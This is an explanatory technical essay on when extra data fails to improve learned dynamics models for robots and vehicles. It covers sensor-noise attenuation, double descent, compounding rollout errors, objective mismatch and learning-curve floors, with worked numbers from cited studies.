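People and robots have different bodies, so video of human hands is further from a robot's own data than a clumsy demonstration is. *UniWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, like LDA-1B, predicts both future images and actions. The team pretrained it on 250 to about 5,000 hours of robot data, with and without a similar amount of first-person video of people working with their hands. They then measured its success on simulated two-armed tasks in scenes that differed from those in the final training.

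Adding human video lowered the success rate in the smallest datasets but raised it once the data reached about 1,000 hours, and the benefit grew as the data did. In the largest dataset, the success rate rose from 62.8 to 67.6 per cent. The team suggest that differences between human and robot recordings interfere with learning in small datasets, while large ones let the model find the dynamics that the two share, but they did not test this explanation.

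The validation loss followed the formula

L(D) = 0.03205 − 0.00302 ln(D)

where D is the total number of hours. Each doubling of the data lowers the loss by about 0.002. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since it predicts a loss of zero at about 41,000 hours, roughly four times the largest dataset.

### Conditions that separate help from harm

The pooling formula for two cars predicts that, under equal pooling, borrowed data help while the engineer has little of her own and hurt when she has plenty. Human video showed the opposite pattern. The formula assumes a model that uses one fixed number for both cars and so cannot adapt to either. A large network can distinguish a moving hand from a moving gripper in the images, so it can learn the two behaviours separately if it has enough data.

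The cable formula can show how this reverses the pattern. It treats volume and variety as independent, so a scene from any category reduces the second term equally. That is plausible for cables, because the same physics governs all the gripper's motions. Suppose instead that the model had to learn each category separately, so that only the scenes within a category counted. With the same constants, the errors would be:

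| Scenes in total | One category | Eight categories, learned separately | Eight categories, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,968 | 3.7 cm | 4.2 cm | 2.7 cm |
| 12,000 | 3.3 cm | 3.1 cm | 2.3 cm |

Variety would then hurt below about 6,500 scenes and help above that. The amount of data needed before variety helps therefore depends partly on how much the conditions have in common. Road and wet grass have less in common than two gripper motions do, which is consistent with OptCar's road error doubling when its real data were spread over four terrains.

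The new data must also resemble the conditions in which the model will work. Data from full slides improve the straight-line tyre model only for a car that slides, and human free play was the least useful training data for judging robot policies. This may be one reason results on variety disagree. *Physical AI* calls the advantage of diversity over volume the most consistent finding in robot learning. But *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites a study by Long and colleagues that kept the dataset at 200,000 clips and found no consistent gain from more varied scenes, objects or interactions alone.

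According to *Physical AI*, better evidence would require experiments that vary the quantity and diversity of data independently and keep the training procedure the same. The cable study did this, though only in simulation. The truck experiment didn't vary quantity and diversity independently, because the specialist and the best multi-terrain copy differed in the amount and variety of real data, as well as in the use of synthetic drives.

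## Can sensor noise or the fitting procedure make extra data useless or harmful?

More data can fail to help even when a recording covers every condition the vehicle will meet and includes every quantity that affects its motion. Sensors make errors when they record the state, and some fitting procedures become unreliable at particular amounts of data.

### Noise in the inputs

Take the one-number system again, x(t+1) = a x(t) + w(t), and suppose the sensor adds an error v(t) to each reading, so that the engineer records m(t) = x(t) + v(t). The errors average zero and are independent of the state and of each other. Least squares on the readings gives

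â = Σ m(t+1) m(t) / Σ m(t)²

As the recording grows, the average of m(t+1) m(t) tends to a × var(x), because errors at two different moments are unrelated and cancel. In the denominator each error multiplies itself, and squares cannot cancel, so the average of m(t)² tends to var(x) + var(v). The estimate therefore tends to

a × var(x) / (var(x) + var(v))

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation." The bias comes from noise in the reading the model takes as input. Noise in the next reading alone would do no lasting harm, because it acts like a larger disturbance and averages out.

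With a = 0.95 and a noise variance one tenth of the signal variance, the estimate tends to 0.95/1.1 = 0.864. A disturbance takes about 19 steps to fall to 37 per cent of its size in the real system, but about 7 in the fitted model. The bias is 0.086, whereas the random error of a noise-free fit would be 0.01 after 1,000 steps and 0.001 after 100,000. A longer recording reduces the random error but not the bias, so the engineer becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

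The same happens with many states. *Sample Efficient Algorithms for Linear System Identification under Noisy Observations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the least-squares error into two parts. One shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, but the other does not shrink because the squared sensor errors and the information matrix both grow in proportion to T.

Extra data can even make the bias worse if they come from sampling faster, because the state changes less between readings while each reading is as noisy as before. The table shows how long a disturbance appears to take to fall to 37 per cent of its initial size when the true time is 1.95 seconds.

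| Noise, as a share of the signal's standard deviation | 10 samples a second | 100 samples a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 s | 1.91 s |
| 10% | 1.63 s | 0.66 s |
| 32% (a tenth of the variance) | 0.68 s | 0.10 s |

The bias is negligible with good sensors and slow sampling, but it is likely to be serious for quantities that engineers calculate from other readings. If a position sensor has an error of 1 cm and the engineer computes speed from successive positions, the speed has an error of 14 cm/s at ten samples a second and 1.4 m/s at a hundred. Consecutive speeds also share a position reading, and an error in that reading raises one speed and lowers the other. This lowers the estimate in the example further, from 0.864 to 0.818.

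The usual test, one-step prediction error on held-out data, does not expose the problem. If the held-out readings are as noisy as the training readings, 0.864 is the best multiplier for predicting the next reading from the current one. Its mean squared error is 0.280 times the signal variance, slightly better than the 0.288 for the true multiplier, 0.95. The difference appears in rollouts, because no new sensor noise enters them after the first step. When the starting state is known accurately, 60 per cent of a disturbance remains after ten steps in the true system, compared with 23 per cent in the fitted model.

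Noise can also change the kind of behaviour a model predicts. Herz, Pals and colleagues (2026) show in *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* that attenuation can push a multiplier from above 1 to below it, so that a growing motion appears to die out. They also fitted the logistic map, x(t+1) = g x(t) (1 − x(t)), a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly. The map becomes chaotic when g reaches about 3.6. As they increased the sensor noise, the best-fitting g fell from above that value to below 3, where the map settles to a single value.

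### Commands logged at the wrong time

Commands and sensor readings usually travel through different devices, so a log may pair a reading with a command that took effect earlier or later. Suppose a car's yaw rate is b times the steering angle a tenth of a second ago, but the engineer fits it to the steering angle now. With unlimited data, her estimate tends to

b × (correlation between steering angles a tenth of a second apart)

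If the driver steers smoothly from side to side, this correlation is cos(2πfτ), where f is the number of cycles per second and τ the timing error. The estimate is 5 per cent too low at half a cycle per second, 19 per cent too low at one cycle and 69 per cent too low at two. As with attenuation, more readings do not remove the error in the recorded input. The bias also depends on the manoeuvre, so adding fast slaloms to a set of gentle drives would make the steering look weaker.

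Timing errors in the log do the most harm when steering is random, which is normally the most informative kind. If the command changes independently at every step and the log is off by one step, the logged command has zero correlation with the measured response, and the model learns that steering has no effect.

The engineer can correct a constant delay by fitting the model with several time shifts and keeping the one with the lowest error. She can also give the model the last few commands and use the fit to determine which ones matter, though this adds unknowns to estimate. Neither method fully corrects a delay that varies from moment to moment.

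### Removing the bias, and what it costs

An instrumental variable is a recorded quantity that is related to the true input but not to the noise. In the one-number system, the previous reading serves:

â = Σ m(t+1) m(t−1) / Σ m(t) m(t−1)

The three readings have unrelated errors, so the top tends to a² × var(x) per step and the bottom to a × var(x), and their ratio is a. For a = 0.95 and the same noise, the random error after 1,000 steps is 0.012, only about a quarter larger than in a noise-free fit. The method is much less efficient when the system settles quickly, because the previous reading is then only weakly correlated with the current one. For a = 0.3, the random error is 3.7 times that of a noise-free fit, and plain least squares has the smaller typical error, even counting its bias, until the recording reaches about 15,000 steps.

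Zhang and colleagues extended this to systems with many states and random commands, using the previous reading of the state together with the current command. They proved that the error shrinks at the same rate as in a noise-free fit, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Their proof requires a stable system and an invertible matrix A, and the error bound grows as A gets closer to being non-invertible. The sensor errors must also be independent from one step to the next. Speeds computed from successive positions break this condition, so the engineer would have to use a reading from two steps back.

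Zhang and colleagues also analyse bias compensation, which in its simplest form subtracts the noise variance from the denominator. This requires an accurate estimate of that variance. In the example, an engineer who overestimates it by half gets 0.95/(1.1 − 0.15) = 1, and her model predicts that disturbances never fade.

A third option is to fit rollouts instead of single steps. In multi-step fitting, the engineer chooses the parameters that best predict the reading k steps ahead. Sensor noise then enters the input once in k steps, and the estimate tends to

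a × (var(x) / (var(x) + var(v)))^(1/k)

With k = 10 this is 0.941, so the bias falls from 0.086 to 0.009. Simulation-error fitting goes further by matching one rollout to the whole recording, and it can also estimate the starting state. It suits machines whose commands largely determine their motion. Where random disturbances matter, they accumulate over the rollout and obscure the effect of the parameters. Long rollouts also take more computation and make the optimisation harder.

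Herz and colleagues found another problem when the model predicts a spread of outcomes as well as an average. The standard score for such predictions penalises a wide spread, but in a chaotic system the spread should widen quickly. In a simple test system, multi-step fitting therefore favoured a model in which small differences grew too slowly. The bias came from approximating the spread with a bell curve, which fits poorly many steps ahead, and would not occur with the exact score.

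State estimation deals with the noise directly. A Kalman filter predicts the next state, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading, by an amount that depends on how uncertain each one is. Herz and colleagues proved that, for the one-number system with bell-curve noise, fitting the model to the filter's prediction errors recovers the true a, along with the sizes of the disturbance and the sensor noise. Nonlinear systems need an approximate filter, for which they offer no such guarantee. Another approach, in *Deep learning of dynamics and signal-noise decomposition with time-stepping constraints* (2018), trains a network while estimating the error in every measurement. This method works with small and very noisy datasets, but each new reading adds to the number of unknowns.

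### Double descent

The other cause is the fitting procedure, which can produce double descent. In this pattern, error falls, rises to a peak, and falls again as the dataset or the model grows. The peak comes where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, isolated the effect in a simple case. An outcome is a weighted sum of d features plus noise of variance σ², and the features are independent random numbers of variance 1. With fewer readings than features, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Minimum-norm least squares picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero. If the true weights have a squared length of 1, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is

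(1 − N/d) + σ² N/(d − N − 1) when N is less than d − 1

σ² d/(N − d − 1) when N is more than d + 1

Nakkiran gives close approximations to these formulas, which are exact for bell-curve features. The term 1 − N/d is the part of the weights that the data have not yet revealed, and it shrinks steadily. The terms in σ² come from fitting the noise, and they explode near N = d. For d = 100 and σ² = 1:

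| Readings | Minimum-norm least squares | With the best ridge penalty (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

With this much noise, the error does not initially fall as readings are added. A model trained on 200 readings is no better than an untrained one that always predicts zero. With a hundredth of the noise variance, the error falls to 0.20 at 90 readings, jumps to 1.0 at 98, and drops to 0.11 at 110.

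To see why, suppose we fit two unknown weights to two readings, with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The readings differ only by 0.1 in the second feature, so the fit attributes the whole difference in their outcomes to that feature, and its estimated weight includes ten times the difference in their noise. When N is close to d, some combination of features almost always varies this little. With many more readings, it would vary enough to average out the noise, and with far fewer, the fit can match the noise using small weights.

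Training a deep network on more examples can also raise its test error, as Nakkiran and others found in the experiments that led to *More Data Can Hurt*. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect with an image classifier trained for up to 4,000 passes through a dataset in which 15 per cent of the images were deliberately mislabelled. These conditions favour the effect, since double descent is most prominent with added label noise and weaker when training stops early, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021).

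### Regularisation

Regularisation discourages extreme parameter values during fitting. Ridge regression, the simplest kind, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the sum of squared errors. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that with the best λ, more data never raise the expected error in the setting above. The best λ is dσ² divided by the squared length of the true weights, which is 100 here regardless of the number of readings. The last column of the table follows from their formula. The expected error also never rises with more data when λ is above the best value, so it is safer to choose λ too large than too small.

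The proof covers independent, normally distributed features, and the team built a counterexample with other data in which the error can rise as data is added, even with the best ridge penalty. But tuning the penalty also removed the peak in their tests with neural networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and image networks, and suggest that routine regularisation may be why.

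### Evidence from dynamics models

*Beyond Occam's Razor in System Identification* (Ribeiro, Hendriks and colleagues, 2020) found double descent in dynamics models, but it varied the size of the model and kept the amount of data fixed. With 400 training points from a simulated system, one-step error peaked when the model had 400 features, and both one-step and rollout error fell again with larger models. Weaker ridge penalties made the peak sharper. One-step error peaked in the same way on ten-second recordings of a real machine in which two electric motors drive a pulley through a flexible belt. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026) found a peak in the error of reconstructing sea temperatures from a few sensors. This peak depended on the number of sensors rather than the amount of training data, and regularisation removed it.

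No published work appears to demonstrate double descent in the number of samples for a vehicle or robot dynamics model. Ribeiro and colleagues' results suggest that the test error of a fixed model with 400 features would peak at about 400 readings, but only with little or no regularisation. This would mislead a team only if it stopped collecting data near that point. Double descent is therefore a much less likely reason for a disappointing learning curve than input noise, which affects every measured state to some degree and does not go away with more data.

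A related instability is a more realistic danger. In *How more data can hurt*, Zhang, Roque dos Santos and Cornelius (2024) simulated a pendulum swinging over three magnets and used a model to predict which magnet the pendulum would end up at. The model predicts the next change in the state as a weighted sum of features of the current and previous states, fitted to noise-free data by ridge regression with a fixed λ. With λ = 0.01, the model predicted the wrong magnet for 23 per cent of starting points after training on 10 trajectories and 18 per cent after 100. After 1,000 trajectories, every rollout diverged to infinity, although the one-step error had kept falling.

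The current and previous states were almost identical because they were only a hundredth of a time unit apart, so the data determined the sum of their weights much better than either weight alone. In the equation for one component of acceleration, the weights on the current and previous speed were 1.3 and −1.5 with 10 training trajectories, 13.9 and −14.2 with 100, and 109.6 and −110.0 with 1,000. If the other terms are ignored, each step multiplies an error in the latest change of speed by 0.01 times the size of the second weight. This factor is 0.14 with 100 trajectories, so the error shrinks, but 1.10 with 1,000, so the error grows at every step.

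The fixed penalty made this possible. The sum of squared errors grows with the number of trajectories while λ stays the same, so each added trajectory weakens the regularisation. When the team increased λ in proportion to the number of trajectories, the instability disappeared, provided that λ was not too small initially. Their other remedy was to add a little noise to the training data. This can work because, by the attenuation formula, input noise adds N × var(v) to the denominator of the least-squares estimate, exactly as a ridge penalty of that size would. This shrinkage biases a model of a noisy recording but can stabilise one fitted to clean data, and in both cases the engineer has to decide how much to allow.

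## Does lower prediction error give better control?

Most teams build a dynamics model to choose actions. Lower prediction error usually leads to better choices, but less reliably than a learning curve suggests. A controller relies on rollouts, in which small errors grow, and it steers the vehicle into situations that the test data may not contain.

### How errors grow in a rollout

Let e(t) be the distance between the predicted and true states after t steps of a rollout that uses the vehicle's real commands. At the next step, the model adds a new error of at most ε. The old error also carries over, because even a perfect model would now start from the wrong state. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the true dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. Then

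e(t+1) ≤ L e(t) + ε

If the rollout starts from the true state, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series gives

e(H) ≤ ε (L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

after H steps, or Hε if L is exactly 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this kind of bound to Asadi and colleagues, who published it in 2018. For a one-step error of 1 mm:

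| L | Largest error after 10 steps | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.05 | 13 mm | 209 mm |
| 1.2 | 26 mm | 45 m |

The true error is often far smaller than the worst case. When L is below 1, the system is stable and the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the rollout. Replanning also limits the error. A controller that looks 10 steps ahead and measures the state again after each step has a worst-case error of 13 mm in each plan, instead of 209 mm.

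Feedback makes the bound especially loose. Timor and colleagues derive a version for a policy that reacts to the state, in which L is multiplied by 1 plus the policy's own largest stretching factor. For the driver following a painted line, with a = 1, b = 0.5 and k = 1, L and the policy's factor are both 1, so the bound doubles the accumulated error at every step. With a new 1 mm error at each step, the bound reaches 1,023 mm after ten steps, but the actual error never exceeds 2 mm because each correction halves the distance from the line. The bound is so much larger because it doesn't account for the direction of the steering, and so allows for corrections that push the car further away.

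Timor and colleagues used 525 simulated cases to test a related bound on the total reward a policy earns. The bound held in every case and was almost exact in a few, but its median overestimate was 29-fold for linear systems and 286-fold for synthetic ones.

The formula can also make a model look too good if test error is used as ε. In the formula, ε is the largest one-step error anywhere the rollout goes, while test error is usually an average over recorded states. If the rollout leaves those states, ε may be much larger than the test error.

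### What extra data buys in a rollout

The bound is proportional to the one-step error ε, so halving ε halves the bound at every horizon. The usable horizon grows by a smaller factor. With L = 1.05, halving ε from 1 mm to 0.5 mm means the bound reaches 209 mm after about 63 steps instead of 50.

Those 13 steps can require a lot of data. Timor and colleagues fitted the exponent of 0.11 for dynamics error to small networks that learned to copy a fixed, randomly generated network with 12 state variables and 4 actions. They did 100 training runs at each of seven dataset sizes, from 2,000 to 200,000 transitions. At that exponent, halving the squared error takes 550 times as much data, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent is 0.09 to 0.13, so the increase could be anywhere from 200-fold to 2,200-fold.

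Over the whole experiment, a hundredfold increase in data cut the squared error by about 40 per cent and the distance by about 22 per cent. With L = 1.05, a 50-step rollout could then run to about 55 steps before the bound reached the same size. If the distance had fallen with the exponent of 0.5 from linear theory, the rollout could have run to about 95 steps.

The slow rate is specific to this task. The error of a second network, which learned to predict the reward from the same inputs, had an exponent of 0.96, perhaps because the reward is one number and the next state is twelve numbers. In the paper's linear problems, the exponents for dynamics error were close to 1.

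### More data for a simulated truck

*Learning the Right Abstraction*, a study of neural reduced dynamics, measured one-step error, rollout error and control for the same simulated military truck on flat ground and soft soil. The full training set had about 82,000 drives on flat ground and 2,000 on soil. The team retrained one network on parts of this data, using the same number of training updates each time. The rollout errors below cover ten seconds and are percentages of the distance travelled. The team chose between models using a combined score, the average of the flat-ground and soil rollout errors.

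| Measure | 20% of the data | 40% | 60% | 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 6.9% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Rollout error, flat | 4.2% | 8.1% | 7.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Rollout error, soil | 9.6% | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| One-step error, flat | 0.0023 | 0.0022 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
| One-step error, soil | 0.138 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.094 |

The combined score improved at every step up to 80 per cent of the data and was slightly worse with the full set. Harry Zhang and Dan Negrut, who ran the study, attribute the last change to chance because they trained each model only once. Chance could also account for part of the improvement, most of which came in a single jump between 60 and 80 per cent. The one-step error on soil fell steadily throughout, while the rollout error on soil rose twice.

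The same paper compares 14 versions of the network, all trained on the full data. On soil, the version with the highest one-step error, 0.114, had the lowest rollout error, 3.7 per cent. When the team removed the input that identifies the terrain, one-step error on flat ground fell slightly, but rollout error there rose from 3.7 to 8.3 per cent. So although the team trained each model on one-step error, it kept the version with the lowest rollout error.

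Rollout error was a better guide to control, but only when the differences in error were large. Zhang and Negrut trained policies by trial and error inside each learned model, then tested them in the full simulator on 20 paths per terrain. The model trained only on flat ground had a rollout error of 194 per cent on soil, and its policy typically strayed 0.85 m from the path there, compared with 0.18 m for the policy from the mixed-terrain model. The model trained only on soil had a lower rollout error on soil than the mixed model, 4.2 against 5.4 per cent, but its policy strayed further, by 0.23 m. The mixed policy had also trained on twice as many paths, which may explain its advantage.

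### The same robot under a different controller

Changing the controller changes which states and commands occur, and this can change how models rank against each other. Agudelo-España, Zadaianchuk and colleagues measured this on a real three-joint robot arm in *A Real-Robot Dataset for Assessing Transferability of Learned Dynamics Models* (2020). A feedback controller moved the joints along sums of three sine waves. They trained several kinds of model on 38 recordings of 14 seconds each, with slow waves in the left part of the workspace. They tested the models on nine new recordings of the same kind, then on faster waves, on the full workspace, and on both together. The models predicted between one millisecond and one second ahead.

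On the same kind of motion, neural networks clearly had the best average ranking. On the new motions, a linear model that received the last ten readings ranked first. Neural networks and Gaussian processes, another flexible method, tended to fall in the ranking, while simpler models rose. Every method had a substantially larger error on the new motions, partly because the arm moved more aggressively. The ranking does not measure how much better the linear model was. The team tested only the predictions and did not use any model for control.

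A fitted rigid-body physics model was perfect in simulation but performed very poorly on the real arm, probably because its equations left out effects such as the behaviour of the motors. Agudelo-España and colleagues point out that a team tuning a model for transfer cannot set aside suitable test data during training if it does not yet know which controller will use the model.

### Objective mismatch

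A controller needs to rank actions correctly, and a model with small errors can still rank them wrongly. Suppose that swerving left would take the bumper car past an obstacle with 30 cm to spare, and swerving right with 20 cm. Model A overestimates both gaps by 20 cm, so it predicts 50 and 40 cm, and the controller correctly goes left. Model B underestimates the left gap by 6 cm and overestimates the right gap by 6 cm, so it predicts 24 and 26 cm. The controller then makes the worse choice and goes right, even though Model B's squared error is about 11 times smaller than Model A's.

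*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to predict accurately but using it to maximise something else, such as the reward for completing a task. The paper contrasts this with classic system identification, in which engineers first record motions that cover every state and action, with practically unlimited data, so that one accurate model can serve any task. A robot that learns by trial and error has much less data, mostly from the routes it took towards its goal.

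Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated two-legged runner, and used each one in a predictive controller. Models with more accurate one-step predictions on recordings of expert performance tended to earn higher rewards, but there was no clear trend when accuracy was measured on data spread over the full range of states and actions. For some models of the cart, the reward peaked and then fell during training while the validation loss was still slowly improving.

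They then took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and used an optimiser to make the reward as low as possible without worsening the one-step prediction score. The optimiser changed only the last layer, about 1 per cent of the parameters. The reward fell to 98, and the score improved slightly. This proves that a model can predict slightly better and still control much worse, but not that ordinary training often produces such models.

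They tried to remedy this by giving more weight to data near the best route. This improved results with small datasets, but results varied more with large ones. Data too close to the route also made the controller fragile, because small deviations took it into states that the model had not learned. The method also needs the best route in advance, which is usually what the controller is supposed to find. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) later reinforced the general finding, reporting that a model's accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions.

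### Why planners find a model's mistakes

A planner compares many candidate action sequences and chooses the one with the best predicted result. A sequence can look best because it is good or because the model overrates it, so searching more candidates also finds more of the model's mistakes.

Suppose the model scores one familiar action correctly. All the other candidates are unfamiliar and three units worse, but the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one unit. Each bad candidate then has a 0.13 per cent chance of looking better than the good one. The planner chooses a bad candidate about 1 per cent of the time when there are 10 of them, 13 per cent when there are 100, and 74 per cent when there are 1,000. In practice, the model makes similar errors on similar actions, so the risk grows more slowly as candidates are added.

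In this example, more data on the familiar action would change nothing. With 1,000 candidates, data that halved the errors on the unfamiliar actions would cut the risk to about one in a million.

Control also depends on how the planner searches. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) compared a world model's predicted distance to the goal with the true distance in a simulator. One planner followed the model's gradient, repeatedly making the small change to its actions that most reduced the predicted distance. The gap between predicted and true distance grew during planning because the planner reached states that were not in the training data. Another planner, the cross-entropy method, samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near them. With this method, the true distance fell along with the predicted distance.

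A task may therefore fail because of the planner rather than the model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with that model and the same computing budget, and search error as the rest of the observed failure rate. Nobody can test every planner, but each one tested puts an upper limit on model error. If the original planner failed on 40 per cent of tasks and another failed on 25 per cent with the same model and budget, model error would be at most 25 percentage points and search error at least 15.

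In other cases the model loses information the planner needs. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) tested a world model in CARLA, a driving simulator. The study measured how well the model's internal state carried the signals needed for driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The state scored 0.85 when it included the latest observation, but 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. The planner used the imagined states, and the car avoided no obstacles. When the researchers supplied the obstacles' coordinates, the car avoided all 28.

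Lower one-step error can help a planner substantially. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planning score learned from real images and then applied to images imagined by a world model. The score's error was 3 per cent larger on imagined images than on real ones with a world model whose one-step error was 0.116, and 74 per cent larger with one whose one-step error was 0.410. Training the score on both real and imagined images cut the 74 per cent increase to 11 per cent without changing the world model.

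### Copying an expert

A policy that imitates demonstrations makes no predictions about motion, but its errors can also grow. A small mistake takes the vehicle to a state that the expert never visited, where the next mistake may be larger. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can happen even in systems that look easy.

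Their main theorem assumes that the expert is smooth and always acts the same way in the same state. It also assumes that the system is smooth and stable, both on its own and under the expert's control, so the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially. The learner sees n demonstrations of H steps each, but it does not know the dynamics and cannot test its policy on the system. Its policy must be "simple", meaning it varies smoothly with the current state, ignores the past and adds no randomness that depends on the state.

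Under these conditions, there are families of problems in which a learner can match the expert's actions to within about n^(−s/k) on the expert's own states. Here k is the dimension of what it must learn and s measures how smooth that is. Yet for any simple learner, at least one problem in the family gives an error in use of at least

constant × 1.05^H × n^(−s/k)

up to a cap. With s = 2 and k = 4, four times the demonstrations halve the error on the expert's states. Over 100 steps, though, the factor 1.05^H is about 131, and making up for it would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

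The proof uses pairs of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In one example, two quantities p and q follow either

p(t+1) = 1.2 p(t) + 0.3 q(t) + u(t), q(t+1) = −0.3 p(t) + 0.6 q(t)

or

p(t+1) = −0.95 p(t) + 0.3 q(t) + u(t), q(t+1) = 0.6 q(t)

Without commands, disturbances fade in both systems. In the first system, p alone would grow by 20 per cent a step, but its link with q pulls it back. The expert sets u = −0.3 q, which keeps p at zero, so the demonstrations never show what to do when p is not zero. A learner that copies this command cancels the link that kept the first system stable. It must then also correct for p, but the two systems need corrections of opposite sign, −1.2 p and +0.95 p. The best compromise, −0.125 p, makes errors grow by 7.5 per cent a step in both systems, or 37-fold over 50 steps.

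A dynamics model fitted to the same demonstrations would not tell the systems apart, because p never moves in that data. A few random pushes on p would provide the missing excitation and distinguish them.

In a simulated problem of this kind, validation loss fell throughout training while the policy's error when deployed rose. Sending random commands worked better than any learned policy because the system was stable when left alone. Policies outside the "simple" class also did better than ordinary imitation. One example is action chunking, in which the policy chooses a short sequence of actions, such as eight, and carries them out without observing the state in between. Its error did not grow exponentially in these tests.

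The theorem describes the worst problem in a family, so it does not predict how a typical robot will behave. The paper also shows that if the system may be unstable on its own, errors can double at every step with any learning method, provided the system has enough state variables (at least 37 for 50 steps). If the expert's states are spread widely enough in every direction and the expert keeps the system stable, ordinary imitation works, and the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that chunking keeps the policy stable if the system is stable without feedback, and that adding noise to some of the expert's commands supplies the missing data around the expert's usual path.

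### Closing the gap between prediction and control

Multi-step training makes the training error more like the error that matters for control. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) compares two ways of doing this. The first fits a separate predictor for each step ahead, so no prediction feeds into another and errors cannot compound. But this adds many unknown numbers to learn. For the bumper car's linear model, with two state variables and one command, a one-step model has 6 unknowns, while separate predictors for ten steps have 150 in total. The second way, which engineers also use to handle sensor noise, fits a one-step model to rollouts and adds no unknowns. Zhang and Negrut rejected the second way for their truck because training through long chains of a model's own predictions is noisy and unstable.

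An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where the models disagree, a planner can treat the prediction as doubtful and avoid the action. This counters the planner's tendency to choose actions that the models overrate, as long as the models' mistakes differ. If no recording shows the car sliding and every model has learned that side force keeps growing with slip angle, the models will all agree that the car can make a turn that is too sharp for its tyres.

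Short rollouts and frequent replanning give errors less time to grow, but short rollouts also limit how far ahead the controller can plan. At 20 m/s, a one-second rollout covers 20 m, but a car needs 23 m to stop on a dry road. A controller that planned only one second ahead would brake too late to avoid an obstacle.

The most direct response is to record what happens under the controller in use. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes this procedure, which reinforcement learning researchers call the Dyna loop. The loop runs the planner in the real environment, adds the recordings, including failures, to the training data, fine-tunes the world model, retrains the planner and repeats. When the planner picks an action because the model overrates it, the recording shows what the action really does, so the new data cover the cases where the model's errors affect control.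 The recordings are still closed-loop data, so they show the effect of the commands clearly only if the commands also vary for reasons other than the state.

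## How can one tell whether more data will help?

An engineer whose dynamics model has stopped improving can run most of the useful tests on recordings she already has. If the tests show that recording more of the same driving won't help, they often also show what to record instead.

### Fitting a curve with a floor

The engineer starts by training the same kind of model on growing portions of her data and fitting the learning-curve formula, including its floor. Suppose the errors on held-out drives are 3.0 with N₀ transitions, 2.5 with 4N₀ and 2.25 with 16N₀. The first fourfold increase gained 0.5 and the next gained 0.25. Each gain is half the last, so b is 0.5, because 4^(−0.5) = 1/2. Future gains of 0.125, 0.0625 and so on add up to 0.25, which puts the floor at 2.0:

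E(N) = 2 + (N/N₀)^(−0.5)

With only the first two results, she might have fitted a power law without a floor, E(N) = 3 (N/N₀)^(−0.13). The two curves agree at first and then separate:

| Data | With a floor | Without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| N₀ | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4N₀ | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 16N₀ | 2.25 | 2.08 |
| 100N₀ | 2.10 | 1.64 |
| 1,000N₀ | 2.03 | 1.21 |

If the error is far above the fitted floor, more of the same data should help. At 16N₀, more data can reduce the error by at most 0.25, or 11 per cent. If a researcher needs an error of 1.9, the curve without a floor predicts that 32N₀ will be enough, but 1.9 is below the fitted floor, so no amount of this data would be enough.

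This calculation needs at least three results and is sensitive to noise. If the last error were 2.20 instead of 2.25, the floor would be 1.75, and if it were 2.30, the floor would be 2.17. She should therefore use more than three sizes and average over several training sets of each. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022), a study of image recognition and similar tasks, warns that a small error in extrapolating accuracy can produce a large error in the estimate of how much data is needed.

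Fitted learning curves can still forecast performance well. According to the survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), Cortes and colleagues were probably the first to fit one, and they predicted the performance of two neural networks on 60,000 examples almost perfectly. But the curve may flatten only beyond the range of the experiment. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) describes a learning curve as a slow start, a power law and a final flat region, yet its experiments reached the flat region only on toy problems.

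An error floor also applies only to the quantity that error is plotted against. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) fitted a floor for robot world models, but it plotted error against computing power, so the floor does not show whether more data would reduce error.

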